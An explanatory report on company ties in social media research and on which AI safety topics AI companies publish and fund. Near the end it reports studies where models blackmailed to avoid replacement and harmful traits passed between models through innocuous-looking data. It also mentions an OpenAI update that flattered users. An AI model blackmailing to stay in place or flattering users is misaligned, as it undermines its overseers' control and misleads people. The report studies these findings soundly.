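A paper counted if at least one of its authors had a tie to any of the four companies. A Google grant counted even if the paper was about Twitter, on the grounds that a study of a competitor's product also warrants disclosure. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was not one of the four.

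The set of papers is small but influential, with mentions in 15,708 news articles and 745 policy documents by November 2025.

### Ties on half the papers

| Group | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% | 5–12% |
| Papers that declare a competing interest | 13% | 10–17% |
| Papers that mention a tie anywhere | 20% | 15–25% |
| Papers with a disclosable tie among the authors | 49% | 43–55% |
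| The 227 papers declaring no competing interests: share with a disclosable tie | 42% | 36–49% |
| Authors with a disclosable tie | 21% | 19–23% |
| Academic editors with a disclosable tie | 34% | 23–43% |
| Named reviewers with a disclosable tie | 30% | 20–40% |

The 42% is the most troubling figure. It means about 95 papers carried a statement of no competing interests when at least one author had a tie recent enough to declare. This needn't be deliberate, since an author might sincerely think a Google grant has no bearing on a paper about Twitter. But disclosed and undisclosed ties were a similar mix of funding, employment and joint work, so confusion about one category doesn't fully explain the problem. Disclosure has not clearly improved over time. Experience with companies also makes little difference. Authors with ten years of company ties disclosed them on about 58% of papers, about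 six percentage points more than authors with one year, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

Most authors had no tie. The researchers measured company support in "company-years", so two years of funding from or joint work with both Meta and Google would count as four. The average author had 1.27 company-years and the maximum was 33. The top tenth of authors held 79% of the total, an average of roughly ten each. This is consistent with companies favouring a few scientists, but public grants also tend to go to a small number of successful people. Only a comparison with public grants could show whether companies are unusually selective.

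Authors with three or more papers in the set were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. This is partly because each paper is another chance to have a tie. If the chance were 20% per paper, an author of six papers would have a 74% chance of at least one. Even so, an editor who wants an experienced reviewer with no company ties has few people to ask.

Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention as the others in citations, news coverage and policy documents. The cause is unclear, as it is for the citation gap in AI research, but access to company data and promotion by company press offices may also contribute here.

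### Editors, reviewers and the check against CVs

Eighty academics edited 167 of the papers. Editors with a company tie recent enough to count handled 35% of these, and none of the published papers disclosed the tie. Journals also expect editors to step aside when a manuscript comes from a collaborator. In 11% of the papers that editors with ties handled (about six), the editor had published with one of the authors that year or in the previous four years. The researchers found no such case among editors without ties.

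The researchers also read the editors' CVs where these were available. CVs can list grants that no published paper acknowledges, so they help show how much the public records leave out. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in published funding statements or in the companies' lists of award winners (95% interval 5% to 25%). Meta accounted for 61% of the missing years and Google for 32%.

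A paper counts as having a tie as soon as one year of support for one author is visible, so multiplying the observed share of papers with ties by seven to correct for the 14% would overstate the true share and give an impossible figure. Suppose a company funds an author in each of the five years before a *Science* paper, and each year has an independent 14% chance of appearing in public records. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.86⁵, or 53%. With two such authors it is 78%. Joint work, the most common kind of tie, also leaves its own published record. The search is most likely to miss short ties, such as a single grant to a single author.

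Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that editors were nearly twice as likely as authors to have a company tie, but they searched CVs only for editors and reviewers. That more thorough search could explain much of the gap between editors and authors, and likewise any gap between reviewers and authors.

The check also matters for AI research, where about 10% of conference papers acknowledge company funding. AI researchers may name their funders more reliably than social media researchers do, but if they don't, the true share could be much higher.

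### Rebuilding the 80% estimate

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 79.9% of the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. Most reviewers are anonymous, so the researchers inferred how often reviewers have ties from the 82 reviewers, across 49 papers, who allowed journals to name them. Of these reviewers, 29.9% had a disclosable tie. If every paper has two reviewers and each has a 29.9% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one has a tie is 1 − 0.701², or 51%.

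In the preprint, 194 papers have known ties among their authors or editors. If 51% of the remaining 101 papers had a tied reviewer, the share of all papers with a tie would be 83%, not 80%.

The likely culprit is the 194. It is 66% of 295, but the 66% comes from the 167 papers with academic editors and doesn't apply to the rest. The other 128 papers can have known ties only through their authors. If author ties are as common there as in the whole set, the sum runs as follows:

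- Papers with academic editors: 66% of 167 ≈ 110 with known ties
- Other papers: 49% of 128 ≈ 63 with known ties
- Remaining papers: 295 − 173 = 122, of which 51% ≈ 62 have a tied reviewer
- Total: (173 + 62) ÷ 295 ≈ 80%

This reproduces the published estimate, so the 80% is probably right and the 194 a slip.

The researchers observed company ties in about 59% of the papers. They inferred the other 21 percentage points of their 80% estimate from reviewers who agreed to be named, who may differ from those who didn't. If anonymous reviewers had ties half as often as named ones, the estimate would fall to 70%, while assuming three reviewers per paper instead of two would raise it to 86%. The estimate counts papers where anyone involved in writing, editing or review was linked to a company, which doesn't show that companies influenced those papers.

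### Users or platforms

The clearest sign that company ties may affect what gets studied is that they are more common in some topics than others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped the papers by the earlier work they cite and found five clusters of 31 to 82 papers each. In three of them (mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour), about half the papers had ties, as expected if ties were unrelated to topic. Ties were more common in research on misinformation sharing, which leaned towards experiments on people sharing false headlines, and less common in research on platform dynamics, which dealt more with how networks are structured and how they change.

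The difference matters because a study of why users share false headlines suggests remedies aimed at users, such as warning labels, while a study of how a platform spreads them may suggest changing the platform. In their companion article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the focus on users to research on personal carbon footprints, which fossil fuel companies sponsored. They point out that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges" that discourage users from sharing bad content.

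They acknowledge that their data can't separate redirection from selection. There are also more innocent explanations. For example, experiments with paid participants cost money, so researchers who run them may have more reason to apply for grants of any kind than those who analyse public posts.

Internal documents can reveal a company's intent, as they did for tobacco. Some of Meta's became public in October 2026 through a lawsuit over harm to minors. In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, O'Connor (2026), a co-author of both papers on industry influence, finds explicit plans in them to bias studies through their design. The documents also describe efforts to discredit Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who argues that social media harms teenagers. Heer (2026) reports in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* that one executive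 hoped to get "Gellman" to write a "take-down piece". The executive presumably meant the statistician Andrew Gelman, who says nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt.

The documents are good evidence of what some executives wanted, but they don't show that any researcher went along with it. A researcher can reach a conclusion that suits a company without having any tie to it. *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (Odgers, 2026) responds to press coverage that seemed to link academic criticism of Haidt's book to Meta. Odgers, who has studied young people's mental health for 25 years, says that Meta does not fund her research and never approached her about what to say in public.

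### Whether joint work should count as a conflict

The 49% would be lower if only money and employment counted as ties, since joint work is the most common tie. Outsiders can't work out how much lower because Bak-Coleman and colleagues have kept the underlying records private to avoid identifying individuals.

There are good reasons to count collaboration with a company as a tie. A scientist who has written one paper with Meta's data may want data for the next, and may hesitate to embarrass the people who can provide it. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, add that personal collaboration can create a sense of obligation that researchers don't notice in themselves. But the category includes both a large study of Facebook with Meta's data and a paper written with a Microsoft scientist on something unrelated, which surely don't carry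 the same risk. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "disclosable ties" instead of calling all these links competing interests.

Their own declaration shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a tie. Google and Meta paid for accommodation at meetings that two of the four attended. One of them was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money. The research centre to which both belong has had funding and computing credits from Microsoft. The best argument for a broad disclosure rule is that it lets readers decide for themselves how much such ties matter. Declaring a tie takes an author one sentence, while barring everyone with a tie from editing or reviewing would exclude many of the field's most experienced people.

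Some published papers disclose more than the usual statement does. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) lists ties that include travel to Meta events and a grant from as far back as 2012. Journals can also add disclosures after publication. *Correction to: Information from social ties predicts conspiracy beliefs* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) adds that the paper's editor had received research funding from Google and Meta and had co-written work with one of the paper's authors. The notice gives no reason for the correction.

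### Meta's 2020 election studies

A company can have a lot of control over research without paying the academics involved, as the largest collaboration of this kind shows. In 2020, 17 outside academics began working with Meta's researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. They took no money from Meta, but their joint work with the company is a disclosable tie.

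The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In the experiments, researchers changed what some users saw, for example by showing posts in chronological order or removing reshared posts. These changes considerably altered people's experience of the platforms but did not reduce polarisation. Removing reshared posts also lowered political knowledge.

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism and mass communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project from June 2020. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the outside team. His article in *Science*, "Independence by permission" (2023), judges the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concludes that the project is not a model for future work with companies. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*,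 interviewed him about the details. Arranged by the five points of control, the division of power looked like this:

| Point of control | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Designed the studies and chose the methods | Could refuse on privacy or legal grounds, and ruled out tests of newly invented features |
| Picking the researchers | Two leaders chose the other 15 | Had already worked with the network they came from |
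| Holding the data | Checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen | Held the raw data and ran the analyses |
| Publishing | Led every paper and had the final say on its conclusions | Reviewed papers for privacy and legal problems, and guided the order of work |
| Disclosing the tie | Refused payment | Paid for the study, with its employees named as authors |

Meta's control of the data mattered most. The lead researchers on one paper wanted data on which individuals followed whom, but Meta refused to provide them. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics regretted not having network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used some. Another team on the project was already working with a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. But former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would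 answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything more, which would leave academics unable to request data they didn't know existed.

The order of the papers is harder to interpret. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they thought the experiments were the least likely to show large effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. As a result, the first headlines about the project suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. But the experiments were also quicker to analyse and more likely to get into a leading journal, which are ordinary reasons to finish them first. The academics agreed to this order, and Wagner doesn't claim to know the motive.

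The choice of experiment may also have favoured small effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue in the companion article that harms such as polarisation build up over years, so a short break from a platform or one of its features is unlikely to reverse them. Wagner adds that an election campaign is probably the hardest time to find a fall in polarisation. These points don't make the findings wrong, but they limit how far the findings apply to a decade of Facebook use.

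Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) emphasises that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" and were not paid. Wagner's account largely supports this for the papers themselves, but that independence did not extend to publicity. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, said the studies added to evidence that the platforms' key features "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal, noting that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out but held it back after the academics protested.

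A more serious problem emerged later. The paper did not make clear that its experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, substantially overlapped with temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm. Meta introduced these "break glass" measures around the election. According to University College Dublin (UCD), a critique by Bagchi, Grabowicz and their co-authors found that the changed algorithm cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%.

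Randomisation doesn't solve this, because the control group saw an unusual version of Facebook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users see 100 untrustworthy posts a week under the normal algorithm, 76 under the emergency algorithm and 90 in a chronological feed. An experiment in normal times would find that the algorithm adds 10 such posts, while one during the emergency would find that it removes 14. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, the original researchers conceded that their results "might have been different" under another change to the algorithm, but maintained that they still hold. Even if the results are correct for autumn 2020, they may be a poor guide to how Facebook usually works.

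Researchers also disagree about how far the academics relied on Meta's categories. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, reject a claim that such projects gave companies "control over the coding of variables". Both worked on the election project, though they agree that companies have too much power over data. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* counters that academics who depend on a platform's own classifiers and definitions produce findings that others can't replicate. The academics may well have chosen every variable, but if Meta's software sorted the posts, outsiders would need Meta's help to check the sorting.

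Wagner wants researchers to have much freer access to raw data, with protection for company scientists who share what they know. The European Union's Digital Services Act partly meets this aim by requiring the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data. Heiss and Freiling report that many platforms have so far interpreted the rules narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without clear justification.

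## Which safety topics AI companies publish on

AI companies fund outside safety research and also do their own. The topics of their own research show what they choose to study when they control the whole project. The most direct comparison with university research is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Sruly Rosenblat of the AI Disclosures Project. They found that companies concentrate on work done before a model's release, such as testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), and publish little about what happens once people use the model. Universities also publish little about that, so companies and universities differ less than the main finding suggests.

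The study records where authors work, not who funds them, so it can show what companies study themselves but not whether they influence what anyone else studies. Company money also reaches the university group. Three of its six universities (MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) were among the four where Abdalla and Abdalla found that 88% of the AI faculty with usable records had a company tie. If that money draws academics towards the companies' topics, the two groups will look more alike, and the comparison will understate how distinctive the companies' agenda is.

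### From 9,439 papers to 1,178

The five companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other three universities are Carnegie Mellon, New York University and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex covers Anthropic and OpenAI poorly, so they added papers from those companies' websites, which brought the total to 9,439 papers.

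They then kept only papers containing words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "testing", which roughly halved the set. A language model checked whether the remaining papers dealt with safety or reliability, and 1,178 did. A language model also assigned each of these to just one of eight topics, based on its title and abstract.

In these counts, each paper is split among its authors' employers, so if two of a paper's ten authors work at Stanford, Stanford gets 0.2 of a paper. The companies produced 255 safety papers, about one in six of their papers on generative AI, and the universities produced 438, about one in eight of theirs. Safety as a whole therefore makes up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers.

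The data include only 64 Meta papers from five years, although Meta is one of the biggest contributors to NeurIPS. Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, so a count of "company" papers mostly describes one company. Some of the added Anthropic and OpenAI papers came from a collection that Delaney, Guest and Williams assembled for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) by searching specifically for work on developing AI safely. The university data had no such addition, so Anthropic and OpenAI may look more focused on pre-release work than they are.

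### What each side publishes

The companies' safety papers are mainly about testing and alignment, and work on both grew quickly over the period. Policy and the risks of deployed products received little attention throughout, and attention to bias declined. Ethics and bias make up a much larger share of the universities' citations than of the companies'.

For a finer breakdown of the work before release, Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

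| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to train models on human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking and honesty | 6 | 8% |
| Everything else | 5 | 6% |

They left out research on the risks of systems already in use, so their figures can't show how much the companies neglect it. Strauss and colleagues measured that separately by searching all the generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety, for words connected to eight areas of risk. The percentages below are their counts divided by each side's total output.

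| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
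| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Any of the eight | 217 (6.1%) | 67 (4.4%) |

If the five companies had matched the universities' 6.1%, they would have published about 93 such papers over the five years instead of 67. Medicine and misinformation account for all of this 26-paper shortfall, because the companies' extra work on accuracy offsets their smaller shortfalls on other topics. The companies and universities are about equal on persuasion and flattery, and both published very little on either topic.

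The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) makes the gap sound much larger, reporting that 96% of companies' "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release. The other 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which aren't about safety, so a paper on making image generators faster would count towards the 96%. Measured against the companies' 255 safety papers, the 67 papers would be 26%, and that is an upper limit because many of the 67 aren't safety papers either. Across companies and universities together, about 39% of the papers in the eight areas count as safety research. Those would be roughly 16% of all safety papers, so pre-release work would still dominate, at about 84%.

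Companies and universities differ much more clearly in citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Even after an adjustment for topic, a company's generative AI paper has about 4.5 times the odds of being among the 1% most cited. A few famous papers can change the totals a lot, though. The data appear to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three quarters.

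### Whether commercial interest explains the gap

Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern to commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. The two causes are hard to tell apart because both direct attention to the model itself. People who fear losing control of AI and people who sell chatbots both want models that follow instructions.

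Delaney and colleagues assessed commercial incentives by asking whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The largest topic in their count was training on human feedback, which researchers first developed as a safety technique and then found made chatbots more helpful. Interpretability came second, and its commercial value is less obvious.

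Concern about existential risk and commercial interest should lead companies to study different things on some topics. People who worry mainly about existential risk would presumably want research on containing an AI that works against its developer. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on that, and only one that deliberately created a misbehaving model to study it. This favours the commercial explanation, although both ideas were new at the time. Companies also gave accuracy twice the share of their research that universities did, which fits the commercial explanation because made-up facts put customers off. Medicine and finance fit it less well, since companies want to sell to hospitals and banks but published proportionally about half as much on these areas as universities did.

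The shortfall in medicine could arise because companies leave clinical studies to universities, which have medical schools. But if companies were relying on universities to study deployed systems in general, we would expect this work to make up more than 6% of university papers.

Companies lead on alignment partly because of their access to models, since outsiders usually can't retrain a company's best model. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how hard it has become for universities to examine or reproduce proprietary systems. But access makes the companies' record on deployed systems look worse, because they hold the logs of how people use their products and still publish proportionally less on those uses than universities, which mostly don't have the logs. This gap is the best evidence of a commercial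 motive in the comparison. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the companies fear lawsuits and competitors, because detailed logs could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. Protecting users' privacy is a more innocent reason to keep logs private, but companies could still publish aggregate results.

A count of papers also can't distinguish research that a company never did from research it kept to itself. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for not publishing:

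- A technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, which would help competitors.
- Details of a defence can help attackers get around it.
- Some results may have national security implications.
- Writing a paper takes time that employees may prefer to spend on something else.

Companies can publish interpretability research fairly safely, but not some of their work on defending models from attack, so their publications probably overstate interpretability relative to defense. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. Some work on deployed systems appears in product documentation or on company websites instead of in papers. Anthropic, for example, lists discrimination, child safety and election integrity among the risks it assesses.

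A company can publish research on a risk without protecting its users from it. In the spring of 2025, users complained that an updated OpenAI model flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. OpenAI later wrote that it had research under way on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made it part of its process for releasing models. That process included no specific test for flattery. The AI Disclosures Project argues that competition for market share led OpenAI to release the update despite conflicting test results. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI, considers it an honest technical mistake by a company that cares more about useful answers than about keeping people hooked.

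The results also depend on how the researchers drew their categories. The topic for deployed products explicitly includes flattery, but the software filed several well-known papers on flattery under alignment, which counts as pre-release work. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted such papers separately by keyword. The keywords can miss papers too: one about diagnosing patients could easily be left out, because a paper counts as medical if its title or abstract mentions hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. The line between testing before and after release is also unclear. When Strauss and colleagues used two language models to sort the testing papers, the models classified only 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with deployed systems, and the share was about the same for companies and universities.

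Commercial interest probably explains part of what companies do and don't publish, especially their silence about what their own logs contain, but it doesn't explain why universities publish so little on the same subjects.

### Safety and ethics across the field

A much larger count shows how common the focus on models is across the field. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7% throughout, and safety papers first outnumbered them in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers (6.0%).

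Safety's share of papers grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. In 2020, 56% of safety papers were about understanding models, mainly through interpretability. By 2025 that share had fallen to 33%, and most safety papers were about attacking or constraining models. This shift suits companies that sell chatbots, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also gave researchers elsewhere a new kind of system to attack.

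Very little of the research uses evidence from systems in use:

| Evidence or method | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Audits of a system | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 4.8% | 0.8% |

Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro deliberately took their definition of safety from leading AI companies' frameworks, which centre on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They count social bias in a chatbot as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem. Combining the safety and ethics papers removes most of the effect of this definition, and the share that draw on deployed systems is still only about 3%. Company employees can't be the whole reason, because even in language processing, where Bosten and Kleinberg found many company authors, most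 papers have none.

The definition of safety also has a large effect on the measured size of the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) used a broader definition that includes general robustness. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg had classed as safety, and their own method put only 27% of them in that group. The two methods agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. Anyone who claims that safety has overtaken ethics therefore needs to say which definition of safety they are using.

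Silva and Oduro attribute the rise of AI safety partly to "political and monetary influence", but they have no data on funding. They coded each paper's topic, methods, evidence, and treatment of harm and race, but not its authors' employers or funders. They also left out preprints and industry reports, where companies publish much of their work. They plan to release the coded papers, which others could then match with affiliations and acknowledgements to see whether company-funded papers differ from the rest.

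Roytburg's study suggests another way a company's agenda could form without instruction from management. More than 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. A company that hires its first researchers from safety is likely to hire their colleagues next, and most of them will keep studying the same topics. Hiring this way would produce much the same pattern as a commercial decision to avoid ethics.

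### Usage data for outside researchers

The comparison by Strauss and colleagues ends in March 2025, and Anthropic has since opened some of its usage data to outsiders. Its Societal Impacts team studies how people use its Claude models with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each one. The tool then groups similar answers, and researchers see only each group's description and size, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic concedes that when AI companies publish this kind of analysis, they often use it to answer their own questions rather than those of outside researchers.

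In 2026 the company let three outside groups choose their own research questions and gave each one results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. Legal and financial questions were prominent, and company papers rarely examine such high-stakes uses. A group at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude and found, for example, that they were more positive when Claude was warm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time Claude saves programmers, and its early results suggest that newer models save more.

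Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the researchers chose the questions and were free to publish results inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude. It asked for some corrections to descriptions of the method. The researchers had more freedom than the academics in Meta's election project, where company employees were co-authors.

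Anthropic still chose partners it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis and had the final say on what data to share. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of answers in each study, mainly those describing how users got around its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. Its suspicion may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check it.

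The tool's known errors don't all favour Anthropic. The company warns that Claude's descriptions of the groups sometimes assume the worst and overstate safety problems, partly because it is encouraged in its instructions to describe harmful behaviour clearly. Anthropic has also published the aggregate data from all three studies, so other researchers can reanalyse them.

The pilot weakens the argument that companies can't share usage data without exposing their users. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results and failed. But the pilot covers only part of the gap that Strauss and colleagues found. None of the three groups set out to study discrimination or misinformation. The data came only from individual users on free or personal plans. Anthropic left out business customers and developers who build Claude into their own products, so the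 results don't cover what happens when a hospital or a bank uses the model.

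## Company grants and fellowships for outside AI safety researchers

Besides sharing data, AI companies pay outsiders to study safety. The companies' control over this work varies widely. Anthropic's staff propose the projects in its fellowship, while OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a British government fund after the fund had chosen its topics and collected its applications. No well-known study has examined whether any of these schemes changed what researchers work on, but the schemes' terms, topics and results show where such an effect could arise.

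In an early example from 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which offered $10 million for technical research on keeping superhuman AI safe. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, according to a university notice, UTS's *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, and graduate students could get $150,000 for a year. OpenAI asked grantees for a short email every quarter, expected them to publish, and invited them to a chat group with its own researchers. There seems to be no public list of recipients, so it is hard to tell what the money produced.

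Four more recent arrangements are better documented:

- The Anthropic Fellows Program pairs outside researchers and engineers with mentors from Anthropic for four months. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.
- The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is a pilot programme that OpenAI (2026) announced in April. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, also with company mentors.
- The Alignment Project is a fund that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched in July 2025. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, along with public bodies and charities.
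- The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that those four companies founded, now runs it.

### Who controls the work

| Point of control | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
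| Setting the question | Mentors pitch projects; fellows choose and shape one | OpenAI lists priority areas and provides mentors | The Institute sets the agenda; applicants propose projects | The fund lists topics; applicants propose projects |
| Picking the recipients | Anthropic | OpenAI | Expert reviewers and a board; funders may also score applications | The fund, which invited its first grantees and later held open calls |
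| Holding the data or model | Fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing | Fellows get credits to use models, but no access to internal systems | Grantees can get cloud computing and model credits | Projects must study released frontier models |
| Publishing | Fellows aim for public output, such as a paper | OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar | Limits vary by project and funder | The fund favours open release unless it could cause harm |
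| Disclosing the tie | Anthropic lists fellows' projects | The announcement has no rule on this | The Institute lists grantees; applicants must declare other funding | The Forum lists grantees and project titles |

Anthropic has the most control over the research questions. Its fellows choose their projects, but from a list the company wrote. The OpenAI announcement does not specify who proposes the projects.

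Companies have the least say over the research questions in the Alignment Project, because the UK AI Security Institute wrote the research agenda and ran the competition. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, with 101 applications shortlisted and 60 funded. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the same number of awards and a total of over £27 million. OpenAI's $7.5 million (£5.6 million) is about a fifth of that total, enough to fund about 12 of the 60 projects at the average of £450,000 each.

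OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money doesn't influence selection and only lets the fund support more projects that had already passed review. The dates support this. Full applications were due in October 2025, four months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution, so applicants had little reason to tailor their proposals to OpenAI.

However, the fund's rules gave companies a way to influence selection. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and Amazon, which had backed the fund from its launch, could have done this, but it is unclear whether either did. Outside advisers guide the fund's research focus. One works at Google DeepMind, and another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants.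 The fund says it considers conflicts of interest when assessing applications.

The Frontier Model Forum, which the AI companies founded, now runs the AI Safety Fund. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. Meridian promised in its calls for proposals that the fund was independent of its funders and that applicants would not be ruled out for criticising them. The Forum may well keep that promise, but researchers who want to criticise the companies must now apply to it for the fund's grants.

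None of the public calls gives a company a veto over unwelcome results. The Alignment Project's terms are the least definite, because it also offers venture capital to for-profit applicants, whose investors may want to keep commercial information private. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) tells applicants to check with the funder before they release results. Grantees own any intellectual property they develop, but the project receives a licence to use it.

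Pooled funds also make company money harder to trace. If a paper funded through the Alignment Project lists only the UK AI Security Institute as its funder, a count like the one by Gnewuch and colleagues would record government funding and miss the companies' share.

### The topics and what came of them

The calls use several specialist terms. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check themselves. Weak-to-strong generalisation concerns whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. AI control means limiting the harm from a model that works against its developer. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave so they can study how it happens. Model welfare research concerns whether a model could have interests that matter morally. An uplift study compares what people can do with and without AI.

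The AI Safety Fund's topics below come from two of its 2024 requests for proposals, one on cybersecurity and one on AI agents. The fund also held a call on biosecurity.

| Scheme | Topics in the call |
|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | "weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability, scalable oversight, and more" |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | "scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and AI control, model organisms, mechanistic interpretability"; also "AI security" and "model welfare" |
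| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | "safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving safety methods"; also "agentic oversight" and "high-severity misuse domains" |
| Alignment Project | "economic theory and game theory", "computational complexity theory", "cognitive science", "learning theory", "benchmark design and evaluation" and others |
| AI Safety Fund | "realistic evaluations of AI cyberoffense", "uplift studies", "emergent behavior analysis", "scalable oversight mechanisms", "synthetic media authentication" and others |

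Anthropic's list matches its own research by design, since fellows work on the company's priorities. Some of those priorities are fairly new. AI control and model organisms are both on the list, but they were almost absent from the company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted up to July 2024. Their inclusion weakens the purely commercial explanation of Anthropic's agenda, which their earlier absence had seemed to support.

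The fellows' work includes both product improvements and inconvenient findings. One fellow developed a way to block new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic made this method a key part of the safeguards on its models. Other fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. In a third project, fellows found that a model can pass on a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. A model that "loves" owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Harmful traits spread the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data, but only when both models had the same base model.

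The Alignment Project's topics are much further from what companies publish. Three of its grants show the range:

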